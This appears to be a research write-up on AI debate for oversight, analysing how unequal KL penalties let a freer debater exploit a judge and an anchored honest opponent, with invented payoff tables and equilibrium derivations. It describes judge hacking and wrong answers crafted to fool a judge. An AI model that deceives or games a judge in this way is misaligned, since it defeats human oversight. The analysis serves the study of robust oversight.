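# Unequal KL penalties in AI debate and exploitation by a less constrained opponent

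## Debate games, KL penalties and how debaters come to be constrained differently

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two models argue for competing answers, a judge who knows less than either reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. In the basic form, set out in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum because one debater wins exactly when the other loses.

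People who train language models often add a KL penalty, which grows as a model's behavior moves away from what it was before training. When two models debate, their penalties can differ in strength. One debater can then use arguments that would be too heavily penalized for the other, so the usual reasons for expecting the honest side to win may not hold.

### Why honest play should win

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter, but one of their examples shows how it can work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some number so large that the judge cannot count them. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half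 in the same way, and they repeat the process until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning reply.

In complexity theory, a judge who can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. If the judge can only check a single answer, that limit drops to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, so Bob has to find the false half every time. He may fail to do so if his training discourages that kind of objection.

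A small experiment gives a rough idea of the honest side's advantage. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater, who both saw the whole image and declared their digits in advance, took turns choosing the pixels. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the short post that accompanied the paper, reports that the liar won the other 11.1% of games and warns that nothing guarantees that training will arrive at optimal play.

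### Equilibrium and exploitability in a two-by-two debate

A policy assigns a probability to each possible statement. An invented game with two moves per side is enough to define the terms, although real debaters choose among vast numbers of statements. The honest debater either explains the evidence for its answer or rebuts its opponent's case. The opponent either asserts a plain falsehood or tries a trick, which is an argument that exploits a known weakness of the judge. Each entry is the honest debater's chance of winning for one pair of moves.

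| | Opponent: plain falsehood | Opponent: trick |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater: explain** | 90% | 30% |
| **Honest debater: rebut** | 50% | 70% |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. In the equilibrium here, the honest debater explains a quarter of the time and rebuts otherwise, while the opponent uses each of its two moves half the time. The honest debater then wins 60% of debates.

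A fixed policy's guaranteed win rate is the lowest win rate any opponent can hold it to. Always explaining guarantees 30%, because an opponent can always use tricks. Always rebutting guarantees 50%. The one-quarter mix guarantees 60%, the most this game allows, so it is the maximin policy. A debater's exploitability is how far its guaranteed win rate falls below that maximum. It is 30 points for always explaining, 10 for always rebutting and zero for the mix. In two-player zero-sum games such as this one, equilibrium policies are maximin policies.

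Both rows of the table are honest, since the debater says what it believes whether it explains or rebuts. Yet its guaranteed win rate ranges from 30% to 60% depending on how it mixes the two. A debater's honesty depends on what it asserts and doesn't determine how well it does against its worst opponent. A debater could also be hard to beat because it is better at trickery. Irving and colleagues saw the danger of conflating honesty with being hard to beat, noting that if training is unstable, agents might learn honesty, forget how to defend it, and then lose to a dishonest variant.

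*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) assigns one debater the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question and the other the most tempting wrong answer. In this set-up, "the honest debater" can only mean the one assigned the correct answer, whatever the model believes.

### What the KL penalty charges for

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy ρ, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

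KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(m) · ln [π(m) / ρ(m)], summed over all moves m.

It is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. Suppose the honest debater in the invented game starts from a reference that explains 80% of the time and rebuts 20%. Moving to the maximin policy (25% and 75%) gives

0.25 · ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ −0.29 + 0.99 = 0.70

in units called nats. For a language model this figure would be a floor. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL to show that the divergence between full responses is at least as large as the divergence between the classes they fall into, so a debater that also changes its wording within each kind of move pays more. The same work notes that the divergence is finite only if the policy avoids every move to which the reference gives zero probability. A penalised debater can make a rare argument common, at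 a price, but it cannot take up one that its reference would never make.

Write W for the honest debater's win rate, and use the subscripts H and O for the honest debater and its opponent. The two objectives are then

honest debater: W(π_H, π_O) − λ_H · KL(π_H ‖ ρ_H)

opponent: 1 − W(π_H, π_O) − λ_O · KL(π_O ‖ ρ_O)

where λ is the penalty strength. A debater with a large λ is anchored, and one with λ at or near zero is free. Against an opponent that always tries the trick, moving from the reference to the maximin policy raises the honest debater's win rate from 38% to 60%. At λ_H = 0.1 the move costs 0.07 and pays for itself. At λ_H = 0.5 it costs 0.35, more than the 0.22 it gains, and the debater does best by shifting only part of the way, to rebutting about 36% of the time.

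The strength of a KL penalty can only be judged relative to the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* makes this explicit by dividing the penalty coefficient by the reward scale. If one debater earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss while the other earns 1 and −1, the same coefficient constrains the second debater half as tightly.

Theoretical work mostly studies games in which both players are constrained equally. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) analyses a zero-sum game in which both players have the same reference policy and penalty strength. This game has a unique regularised equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by deviating once its own penalty is counted. The paper measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by the duality gap, which lets each player deviate but penalises the deviation. Guaranteed win rate, by contrast, applies no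 penalty to the attacker. A pair of policies can therefore have a duality gap of zero even when an unpenalised opponent could greatly reduce the honest debater's win rate.

Trainers have good reasons to use a KL penalty despite its drawbacks. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the penalty guards against policies that exploit them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an objective with no penalty ignores the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists stability and fluency among the benefits, but notes that if the original model sometimes produces bad outputs, the best penalised policy will too.

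In debate, the reward is the judge's verdict, so the risk is judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Arnesen and colleagues used a KL penalty in training to keep debaters from drifting into degenerate solutions. A KL penalty on the opponent discourages tricks. The same penalty on the honest debater preserves whatever honesty its reference model had, but also discourages learning the rebuttals that beat those tricks.

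### Where the inequality comes from

A trainer can choose to constrain the debaters unequally, perhaps keeping the honest debater close to its reference model so that it stays readable and truthful, while leaving its opponent free to search for weaknesses. No published debate experiment appears to have set λ_H and λ_O separately, but unequal coefficients are common within a single training recipe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none is often better for mathematics. The references can differ too. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so the model can move far from its starting point in small steps. A debater trained this way and one with a frozen reference would have very different amounts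 of freedom at the same λ.

Debaters can also be constrained unequally without anyone choosing it, because they play different roles. In many designs a proposer gives an answer and a critic reads and attacks it, and both may be the same weights under different prompts. Combining roles is already normal outside debate. The DeepSeek-V4 report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, for example, describes a network that both writes responses and grades them. When debaters share weights, one KL coefficient covers both roles, but the reference behaves differently under each prompt. A policy that always makes a certain move has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of making it. If the reference makes the critic's best attack one time in five, always making that attack gives a divergence of 1.6 nats. If it makes the proposer's best defence one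 time in a thousand, always making that defence gives 6.9. At λ = 0.1 the critic's penalty is equivalent to 0.16 of win rate and the proposer's to 0.69, which is more than almost any defence could add. Length matters too, because divergence adds up over the tokens of a speech (the word fragments that a model emits one by one). At 0.01 nats a token, a 600-token proposal accumulates 6 nats and a 150-token critique 1.5.

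The third way debaters come to be constrained differently is through deployment. A debater trains against one opponent and later, with its own policy frozen, meets another, which someone else may have trained or fine-tuned with no penalty. In the invented game, a heavy penalty might leave the honest debater at its reference policy, explaining 80% of the time, while an equally anchored training opponent asserts plain falsehoods 90% of the time. The honest debater then wins about 78% of its training debates. Against an unpenalized deployment opponent that uses only the trick, it wins 38%, though it is just as honest as before. In its post, OpenAI excluded this kind of problem from the start, describing debate as a source of training signal that does not address adversarial examples or distributional shift.

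### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

The likelihood of a debater facing an unconstrained opponent depends on how people now train language models. Much recent work builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. GRPO originally included a KL term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO adds this term to the training loss, whereas older practice subtracted it from the reward.

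Many developers have since removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made the influential argument that the penalty is unnecessary for training long chains of reasoning, because the model has to move far from where it started, whereas training on human feedback aims to adjust a model without moving it far. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) reported that dropping the penalty did not compromise stability. By the end of that year, *Olmo 3* (2025) described removal as common practice and reported no over-optimisation from it. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the penalty from its reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did without it because a reference model would not fit into the memory of two GPUs. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) lists the KL penalty as "None" in its settings for agents that work in a computer terminal.

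Some recent papers still use a KL penalty. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.01 for several kinds of agent, and *Clearing the FoG* (2026) uses 0.03 for an agent that searches knowledge graphs. These coefficients are much smaller than the strengths in the invented game, but the total penalty can still be large because divergence over a long response can run to many nats. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a debater that wins half the time, so a coefficient of 0.03 would act roughly like λ = 0.015 on win rate. The penalty for a shift of 20 nats would then equal a drop of 0.30 in win rate.

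Comparisons of training with and without the KL penalty do not settle which is better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, describes an ablation by the Skywork-OR1 team in which the penalty held the model so close to its reference that its mathematics scores stopped rising, but two other projects kept the penalty and still improved substantially. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that read images, the model trained without the penalty scored higher on a reasoning test at most steps but later declined, while the penalised model kept improving and scored higher on general benchmarks throughout. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference in mathematics performance and infers that its unpenalised models had stayed fairly close to the base model anyway, which is possible because removing the penalty does not by itself push a model away from its reference.

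All of this evidence comes from teams that publish their methods, and *DAPO* says that the leading laboratories conceal theirs. It also comes largely from tasks where a program or an answer key can check the result. *DAPO* scores answers by a fixed rule to avoid the reward hacking that learned rewards can encourage. A debate judge is much closer to a learned reward than to an answer key, so the case for dropping the KL penalty applies poorly to debate, and a careful developer training an honest debater would probably keep it. An off-the-shelf reasoning model trained without a penalty has not been trained specifically to fool judges. But someone who fine-tuned it on a judge's verdicts with the same recipe would, by default, be training a debater without a KL penalty.

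## Equilibrium when the two penalties differ in strength

In a simple model of debate, penalising the honest debater but not its training opponent often does not make the honest debater weaker. A moderately penalised honest debater can settle on exactly its maximin policy when it trains against an unpenalised opponent, but when the opponent has the same penalty, it settles on a policy that an unpenalised opponent can exploit. The model assumes that both debaters choose their moves at the same time, so it does not cover debates in which a critic reads the proposal before attacking it.

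### Two penalties in one zero-sum game

Let A be a table of win rates like the one in the previous section, with the entry A_ij for the honest debater's move i and its opponent's move j. If the honest debater mixes its moves with probabilities x and the opponent with probabilities y, the honest debater wins xᵀAy of the time. The honest debater then chooses x to maximise, and the opponent chooses y to minimise,

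F(x, y) = xᵀAy − λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H) + λ_O · KL(y ‖ ρ_O).

One expression, F, can serve for both debaters because the opponent's penalty does not depend on x and the honest debater's does not depend on y. Each debater can therefore ignore the other's penalty when choosing its own policy, and the game stays zero-sum in F however much the two strengths differ. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of objective for any number of players, each with its own penalty strength and reference policy (called an "anchor policy").

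To find the honest debater's best reply to a fixed y, consider moving a little probability from one move to another. A little more probability on move i changes F at the rate (Ay)_i − λ_H · [ln(x_i/ρ_H(i)) + 1]. At the best reply this rate is the same for every move, since otherwise a further shift would help. Solving for x, and doing the same for the opponent with the sign reversed, gives

x_i ∝ ρ_H(i) · exp((Ay)_i / λ_H)

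y_j ∝ ρ_O(j) · exp(−(xᵀA)_j / λ_O).

Each debater starts from its reference policy and multiplies the probability of each move by a factor that grows exponentially with how well the move does. At a regularised equilibrium, both debaters' strategies satisfy this rule at once.

In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same form with a separate reference for each player but one shared penalty strength. They point out that a move the reference almost never makes will stay negligible whatever its estimated payoff, and count this as a safeguard against bad estimates. Whether the move stays negligible depends heavily on the penalty strength. Suppose the honest debater's reference makes a certain rebuttal one time in a thousand, and the rebuttal always wins while every other move always loses. At λ_H = 0.25, the exponential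 multiplies the rebuttal's odds by about 55, so the debater uses it only 5% of the time. At λ_H = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the debater uses it 96% of the time.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

For any two positive penalty strengths there is exactly one equilibrium, so it makes sense to ask where it moves when one penalty changes. The standard minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists, because F is continuous, concave in x and convex in y, and each debater chooses from a closed and bounded set of probabilities.

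Uniqueness follows from a lemma in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. They show that a player who departs from its best reply loses exactly the penalty strength times the KL divergence between the policy it plays and the best reply. They prove this for two players with a common strength, but each half of the lemma involves only one player's penalty, so it holds with separate strengths too. Now suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) were both equilibria. Since x is the best reply to y, and y′ is the best reply to x′,

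F(x, y) − F(x′, y) = λ_H · KL(x′ ‖ x)

F(x′, y) − F(x′, y′) = λ_O · KL(y ‖ y′).

Adding the two lines shows that F(x, y) is at least as large as F(x′, y′). Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality. The values are therefore equal and both divergences are zero, so the two equilibria are the same.

The argument also holds when the opponent has no KL penalty (λ_O = 0). The second line then becomes "at least zero", which is still enough to force x = x′. The anchored debater's policy therefore remains unique, but the opponent may have several equally good policies, for instance when two of its tricks work equally well against every policy the anchored debater could play.

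*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) models players who learn to favour moves that have worked well, each with its own exploration rate that keeps some randomness in its choices. It proves that in zero-sum games, and in networks of such games, players with positive exploration rates converge exponentially fast to a unique quantal response equilibrium, however unequal the rates. The theorem also holds when one player's payoffs are scaled by a positive constant, so rewarding the debaters on different scales does not create extra equilibria.

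Their exploration term is an entropy bonus, which is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Other references fit the theorem once they are moved into the payoffs. Expanding the KL terms in F turns it into an entropy-regularised game with the win rates

A′_ij = A_ij + λ_H · ln ρ_H(i) − λ_O · ln ρ_O(j).

The KL penalty therefore handicaps moves that are less likely under the reference policy, in proportion to the penalty strength. If an honest debater has λ_H = 0.25 and its reference policy makes one move nine times as likely as another, the debater acts as if the likelier move earned an extra 0.25 · ln 9 ≈ 0.55 of a win.

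A separate proof by Jacob and colleagues shows that when both players use their algorithm, piKL-hedge, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies over time approach an equilibrium of the game with player-specific penalties. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The same paper applies the algorithm to Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game. For language models, results about the final policy are more useful, because computing an average over all of training means storing many versions of the network.

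### The honest debater trains against a soft minimum

Substituting the opponent's best reply into F removes y from the problem. The honest debater is left to maximise S(x) − λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H), where

S(x) = −λ_O · ln Σ_j ρ_O(j) · exp(−(xᵀA)_j / λ_O).

Here (xᵀA)_j is the honest debater's win rate when its opponent always makes move j, and S(x) is a soft minimum of those win rates. As λ_O approaches zero, the lowest win rate dominates the sum and S(x) approaches the guaranteed win rate. As λ_O grows without limit, S(x) approaches the average win rate against the opponent's reference policy.

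Suppose a policy wins 90% of the time against one of two moves and 10% against the other, and the opponent's reference policy makes both equally often. The policy's guaranteed win rate is 10%. Its soft minimum is 26% at λ_O = 0.25 and 42% at λ_O = 1, and it approaches 50% as the opponent's penalty grows. The policy's weakness doesn't change, but it lowers the policy's training score less when the opponent is too constrained to exploit it fully.

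The soft minimum equals the honest debater's win rate in training plus the penalty the opponent incurs, so it is usually a little higher than the win rate a developer would observe. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) studies equal strengths with entropy bonuses and bounds the gap between a policy's regularised worst case and its true worst case by the strength times the logarithm of a player's number of moves. With two moves and a strength of 1, the bound allows a gap of 0.69, so it gives little reassurance unless the penalty is weak.

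### A worked example: where to look for the flaw

An invented inspection game shows the size of these effects. The opponent has to defend a false answer with an argument that contains one flaw, which it can hide in either of two places. The honest debater has time to check only one place, so it has to guess, and it wins only if it finds the flaw. The prime-counting example was similar in that one of Alice's two half-counts had to be false, but Bob could tell which one.

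Without penalties, each debater does best to pick a place at random, and the honest debater wins 50% of the time. Suppose, though, that the honest debater's reference checks the first place 90% of the time, while the opponent's reference hides the flaw evenly. Let p be the probability that the honest debater checks the first place, and q the probability that the opponent hides the flaw there. The equilibrium formulas reduce to

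ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln 9 + (2q − 1)/λ_H

ln[q/(1 − q)] = −(2p − 1)/λ_O.

The guaranteed win rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, because an unconstrained opponent always uses the place the honest debater checks less often. The table holds λ_H at 0.25 and varies only the penalty on the training opponent.

| Opponent's penalty strength in training | Honest debater checks first place | Opponent hides flaw in first place | Win rate in training | Guaranteed win rate |
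|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 50% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 24% | 48% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 28% | 45% | 38% |
| 1 | 76% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| growing without limit | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The guaranteed win rate falls steadily as the opponent's penalty rises. Even when the two penalties are equal (middle row), the honest debater is 12 points below its maximin guarantee. It does best in the top row, where the inequality looks least favourable to it.

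The win rate in training stays between 43% and 50% while the guaranteed win rate drops from 50% to 10%, so it gives almost no warning of the drop. It recovers when the opponent becomes too constrained to adapt, so a developer who judged these runs by their training win rates would rate the first and last equally.

### Why the anchored debater does not give way to a free opponent

The honest debater's reference favours checking the first place. If the honest debater checks there more than half the time, an unconstrained opponent always hides the flaw in the second place, and the honest debater then gains by checking the second place instead. At equilibrium, the opponent hides the flaw in the second place 77% of the time, so checking there wins 77% of debates and checking the first place wins 23%. The difference of 55 points (before rounding) exactly offsets the bonus of 0.25 · ln 9 that the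 reference gives to checking the first place.

An anchored opponent cannot make this correction as easily. At λ_O = 1, it would hide the flaw in the second place only 73% of the time, even if the honest debater never looked there. The honest debater therefore moves towards its reference until its own penalty is small enough for the opponent's limited response to balance.

An opponent with no KL penalty can offset the honest debater's penalty only up to a limit. At most, it can hide the flaw in the second place every time, which makes checking there worth 100 points more than checking the first. The honest debater therefore stays at its maximin policy only while λ_H · ln 9 is at most 1, or λ_H is at most about 0.455. Above that threshold it departs from the policy, and its guaranteed win rate is 45% at λ_H = 0.5 and 23% at λ_H = 1. Training against an unpenalised opponent is still better than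 training against an equally penalised one, which guarantees the honest debater only 14% when both strengths are 1.

*Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for a different penalty, the squared length of the vector of probabilities. If only one player has a penalty and its strength is below a threshold that depends on the game, that player's equilibrium policy is exactly a minimax policy of the original game (for a player who minimises, the counterpart of a maximin policy). If both players have penalties, their equilibrium policies generally only approximate those of the original game.

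Their explanation is geometric. A player's worst-case payoff, plotted against its policy, consists of straight pieces that meet in a corner at the optimum. Moving away from the optimum lowers this payoff in proportion to the distance moved, and a weak penalty is too small to offset the loss. Penalising the opponent replaces the worst case with the soft minimum, which rounds off the corner. Near the top of a rounded peak, a small move barely lowers the payoff, so even a very weak penalty on the honest debater will shift its policy, unless its reference is already a maximin policy. Rounding off corners is often useful in optimisation, and Abe and colleagues note that a well-known technique due to Nesterov does it deliberately by penalising only the opponent. In debate, it has the side effect of hiding weaknesses from the honest debater.

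The example is a biased version of rock–paper–scissors in which one of the three pairings counts three times as much as the others. The minimax policy is to play the three moves 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. When only one player has a penalty, that player keeps to this policy at every strength below 2.5. When both players have one, the equilibrium differs from that of the original game at every positive strength. The 2.5 limit in the first case follows from the equilibrium conditions, which require the unpenalised player to change its own mix of moves to keep the penalised player at the minimax policy. At a strength of 1.5, the unpenalised player has to play the moves 32%, 60% and 8% of the time. At 2.5, its use of the third move would reach 0% and could not fall further.

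Leonardos and colleagues observe the same limit in a two-player game where only one player explores. If that player's exploration rate is high enough, the other player may end up making the same move every time. In their simulations, both players settle down if just one explores, but circle the equilibrium without reaching it if neither does. Abe and colleagues prove that their own one-sided method converges at an exponential rate. These results suggest that a penalty on the honest debater alone could help to stabilise training without weakening that debater's guarantee, although neither paper involves training language models.

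The effect also appears in the explain-or-rebut game from the previous section, where the honest debater explains 80% of the time under its reference policy and 25% of the time under its maximin policy. When it trains against a free opponent, the honest debater plays its maximin policy exactly for any λ_H up to 0.16. At λ_H = 0.1, the opponent uses its trick 81% of the time instead of 50%. At λ_H = 0.5, the opponent always uses the trick, while the honest debater still explains 64% of the time and guarantees itself 44% instead of 60%.

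The more lopsided the honest debater's reference is, the weaker the penalty it can tolerate. In the inspection game, a reference that checks the first place 60% of the time would allow a λ_H of up to 2.5, while one that checks it 99.9% of the time would allow only 0.14. The reference can be much more lopsided between whole speeches, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If one speech is 20 nats more likely than another under the reference, and the two speeches otherwise play the same roles as the two places, the threshold is 0.05. That is still above the effective strength of roughly 0.015 estimated earlier for a recent recipe with a coefficient of 0.03.

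With a KL penalty, the result is exact only if the maximin policy uses every move that the reference uses. The KL penalty gets ever steeper as the probability of a move approaches zero, so a penalised debater never completely stops making a bad move that its reference makes. Suppose the honest debater's reference in the inspection game wastes its turn 10% of the time by checking neither place, and otherwise keeps its nine-to-one preference. After training against a free opponent at λ_H = 0.25, the debater still wastes 2.4% of its turns, and its guaranteed win rate is 49% instead of 50%. At λ_H = 0.1, the waste falls to about 0.1%. The squared penalty that Abe and colleagues use does not steepen in this way, which is why their theorem can guarantee an exact match.

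Anchoring works better in games with several maximin policies. Below the threshold, and subject to the same qualification about abandoned moves, the penalised debater picks the maximin policy closest to its reference. If there are many equally safe ways to argue a case, a penalty can keep the honest debater close to its original style without weakening its guarantee.

### The distortion lands on the freer debater

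When the honest debater plays its maximin policy, its penalty distorts the opponent's policy rather than its own. In the inspection game, the free opponent hides the flaw in the second place 77% of the time, so an honest debater that always checked there would win 77% of debates. Only its penalty keeps the honest debater from exploiting this.

The same thing happens in reverse if a developer removes the honest debater's penalty and penalises the opponent. Suppose that λ_H is zero, λ_O is 0.25 and the opponent's reference hides the flaw in the first place 80% of the time. At equilibrium, the opponent plays its maximin policy, hiding the flaw in each place equally often. To keep the opponent at that policy, the honest debater has to check the first place 67% of the time, which offsets the reference's bias towards that place. Training therefore leaves the honest debater with a guaranteed win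 rate of 33%, which is 17 points below its maximin guarantee, even though it has no penalty.

Abe and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method. Penalising one player finds a safe policy only for that player, so finding one for the other requires solving a second game in which the other player is penalised. A developer who wants the honest debater to be robust, and doesn't need the training opponent to be, would penalise the honest debater.

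Another way to remove the distortion is to weaken both penalties as training goes on. Zeng and colleagues prove that gradient training with a gradually shrinking entropy bonus converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and Leonardos and colleagues suggest a similar schedule. But if the honest debater was penalised to keep it readable or truthful, a schedule that removes the penalty also removes that benefit. Removing only the training opponent's penalty leaves the honest debater's in place.

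### When the deployment opponent is freer than the training opponent

An honest debater with λ_H = 0.25 that trains against an opponent with λ_O = 1 wins 43% of its training debates. If the honest debater is then frozen and faces an opponent with no KL penalty, that opponent always hides the flaw in the second place, and the honest debater's win rate falls to 24%. If the training opponent had been penalized so heavily that it never left its reference policy, the honest debater's win rate would have fallen from 50% to 10%.

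These losses arise because the honest debater trains against one opponent and then meets a less constrained one after training has stopped. If it had kept training against the unconstrained opponent, it would have returned to checking both places equally. The honest debater's own penalty does not explain the losses by itself, since with the same penalty and an unconstrained training opponent it would guarantee itself 50%. Inequality between the penalties does not explain them by itself either, since equal penalties of 0.25 still leave the honest debater with 38%.

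With a free training opponent, the honest debater's win rate in training equals its guaranteed win rate in this model, even when λ_H is above the threshold, because a free opponent in equilibrium already does the most damage it can. At λ_H = 1 both rates are 23%, which is poor, but the developer can see this before deployment. The honest debater's policy also has the highest guaranteed win rate of any policy at least as close to its reference. If another such policy had a higher rate, it would score higher on S(x) − λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H), which the honest debater has already maximised.

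Jacob and colleagues bound the "exploitability" of each player's policy, but in their proof the term means how much a player could gain by changing its own policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. In the inspection game with λ_O = 1, the honest debater could gain 20 points by always checking the second place, while its guaranteed win rate is 26 points below the maximin level. The 20-point gain depends on how the training opponent plays, whereas the guaranteed win rate holds against any later opponent.

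All of this assumes the free opponent finds its best reply. Even with no penalty, an opponent that starts from the same model as the honest debater and trains briefly may never try the tricks a determined attacker would find. The honest debater would then learn much as it does against an anchored opponent.

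## Unequal penalties when the critic answers a proposal it has read

When both debaters move at the same time, an unconstrained opponent's own adjustments can cancel the effect of the honest debater's KL penalty. In most debate training, however, the critic reads the proposal before attacking it. A heavily penalised critic can then keep losing to an unconstrained proposer that gives wrong answers, because nothing the proposer does offsets the critic's penalty. Reducing that penalty helps only while the critic's new attacks hurt wrong answers more than correct ones.

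### What the last word is worth

In the explain-or-rebut game, the honest debater wins 60% of debates when both sides choose at once. If it moves first and its opponent sees the move, explaining wins 30% and rebutting wins 50%, so it rebuts. If the honest debater moves second, its opponent does best with the trick, and the honest debater rebuts and wins 70%, which is 20 percentage points more than when it moves first.

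Randomising protects a debater only if its opponent can't see its move before replying. The mix that guarantees 60% in simultaneous play wins just 45% when the opponent sees each move, because the opponent can use the trick after every explanation and a plain falsehood after every rebuttal. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) study a similar game, where a Leader writes a response to a prompt and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that a preference model likes better. Mixing can help in the standard leader–follower model, where the follower knows only the leader's policy, but they point out that the leader gains nothing by randomising once the follower sees the actual response. A proposer's guaranteed win rate is then the average of what its proposals win against the best attack on each, so its maximin policy is to always make the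 proposal with the highest win rate against the best attack on it.

The Follower gains from answering second only when no single response beats all the others. If one does, the Leader can choose it and the Follower can do no better than repeat it. Pásztor and colleagues contrast this with a population whose preferences form a cycle. To put numbers on their example, suppose 40% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. Most judges then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Leader's best choice is A, but the Follower can answer with C, and A then wins 40% of the time. Simultaneous play would give each side 50%. A proposer is at the same disadvantage when, for every answer it could give, including the correct one, the critic has an attack that would convince the judge.

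The advantage of speaking second also depends on how well the model can use the first response. In experiments with a small language model, the preference model favoured the trained Follower's responses over the Leader's in about 60% of comparisons. The figure was 55% for the untrained model when asked to improve its own responses, and only 40% for a model trained in the usual way on a reward model. The Follower rewrote responses rather than criticising them, so these figures apply only loosely to debate.

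### Working backwards from the critic's reply

Let A_ij be the proposer's win rate when it makes proposal i and the critic replies with attack j. The critic has proposal i in front of it and chooses probabilities c(j|i) to minimise

Σ_j c(j|i) · A_ij + λ_C · KL(c(·|i) ‖ ρ_C(·|i)).

This is the best-reply problem from simultaneous play, except that the critic faces a known proposal instead of an average over possible ones. Its solution is

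c(j|i) ∝ ρ_C(j|i) · exp(−A_ij/λ_C).

Proposal i therefore wins w_i = Σ_j c(j|i) · A_ij of its debates, and a proposer that anticipates these replies chooses

x_i ∝ ρ_P(i) · exp(w_i/λ_P).

Pásztor and colleagues derive both formulas, giving each player its own reference and penalty strength. They note that the Follower's reply to a response doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives that response. The two debaters' equations are therefore no longer coupled, and one can solve the critic's first and then the proposer's. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tests debate protocols with best-of-n sampling instead of training, calculates in the same order. It first computes each proposal's expected judge score after the critic has picked the most damaging of several critiques, then selects among proposals by those scores.

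*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) extends the calculation to decision trees of any depth, with a separate parameter at every decision point. Each parameter corresponds to 1/λ, or to −1/λ where an adversary moves. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (2018) likewise gives a player and its opponent separate KL constraints, so that a designer can adjust how well each plays.

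A penalty on the second speaker reduces the advantage of speaking last. In the explain-or-rebut game, an unpenalized opponent that moves second limits the honest debater to 50%, while one with a penalty strength of 0.25 and an even reference limits it to 56%.

### An anchored critic and a free proposer

In an invented example, a free proposer can give a correct answer, which wins 60% of the time whatever the critic does, or a wrong answer written to appeal to the judge. The wrong answer wins 80% of the time if the critic misses its flaw and 10% if the critic finds it. The critic's reference policy finds the flaw 2% of the time. The critic is the honest debater whenever the answer is wrong.

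Finding the flaw raises the critic's chance of winning by 70 percentage points, so its penalised policy multiplies the odds of finding it by exp(0.7/λ_C). At λ_C = 1 the critic finds the flaw 4% of the time, and the wrong answer wins 77% of debates. That share falls to 68% at λ_C = 0.3, 52% at 0.2 and 13% at 0.1. The proposer does better with the wrong answer as long as the critic finds the flaw less than two times in seven, which holds when λ_C is above about 0.235. A proposer with no penalty always gives the answer that wins more often, so it switches from the wrong answer to the correct one when λ_C drops below that value.

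In the inspection game, a free opponent's adjustments offset the honest debater's penalty. When the critic has read the proposal, finding the flaw is worth 70 points however often the proposer lies, so the critic's incentive cannot grow to match its penalty. A proposer trained against this critic learns to rely on that limit. At λ_C = 0.3, such a proposer wins 68% of its training debates with wrong answers. Against a free critic, it would win 10%, while a proposer that always gave the correct answer would still win 60%.

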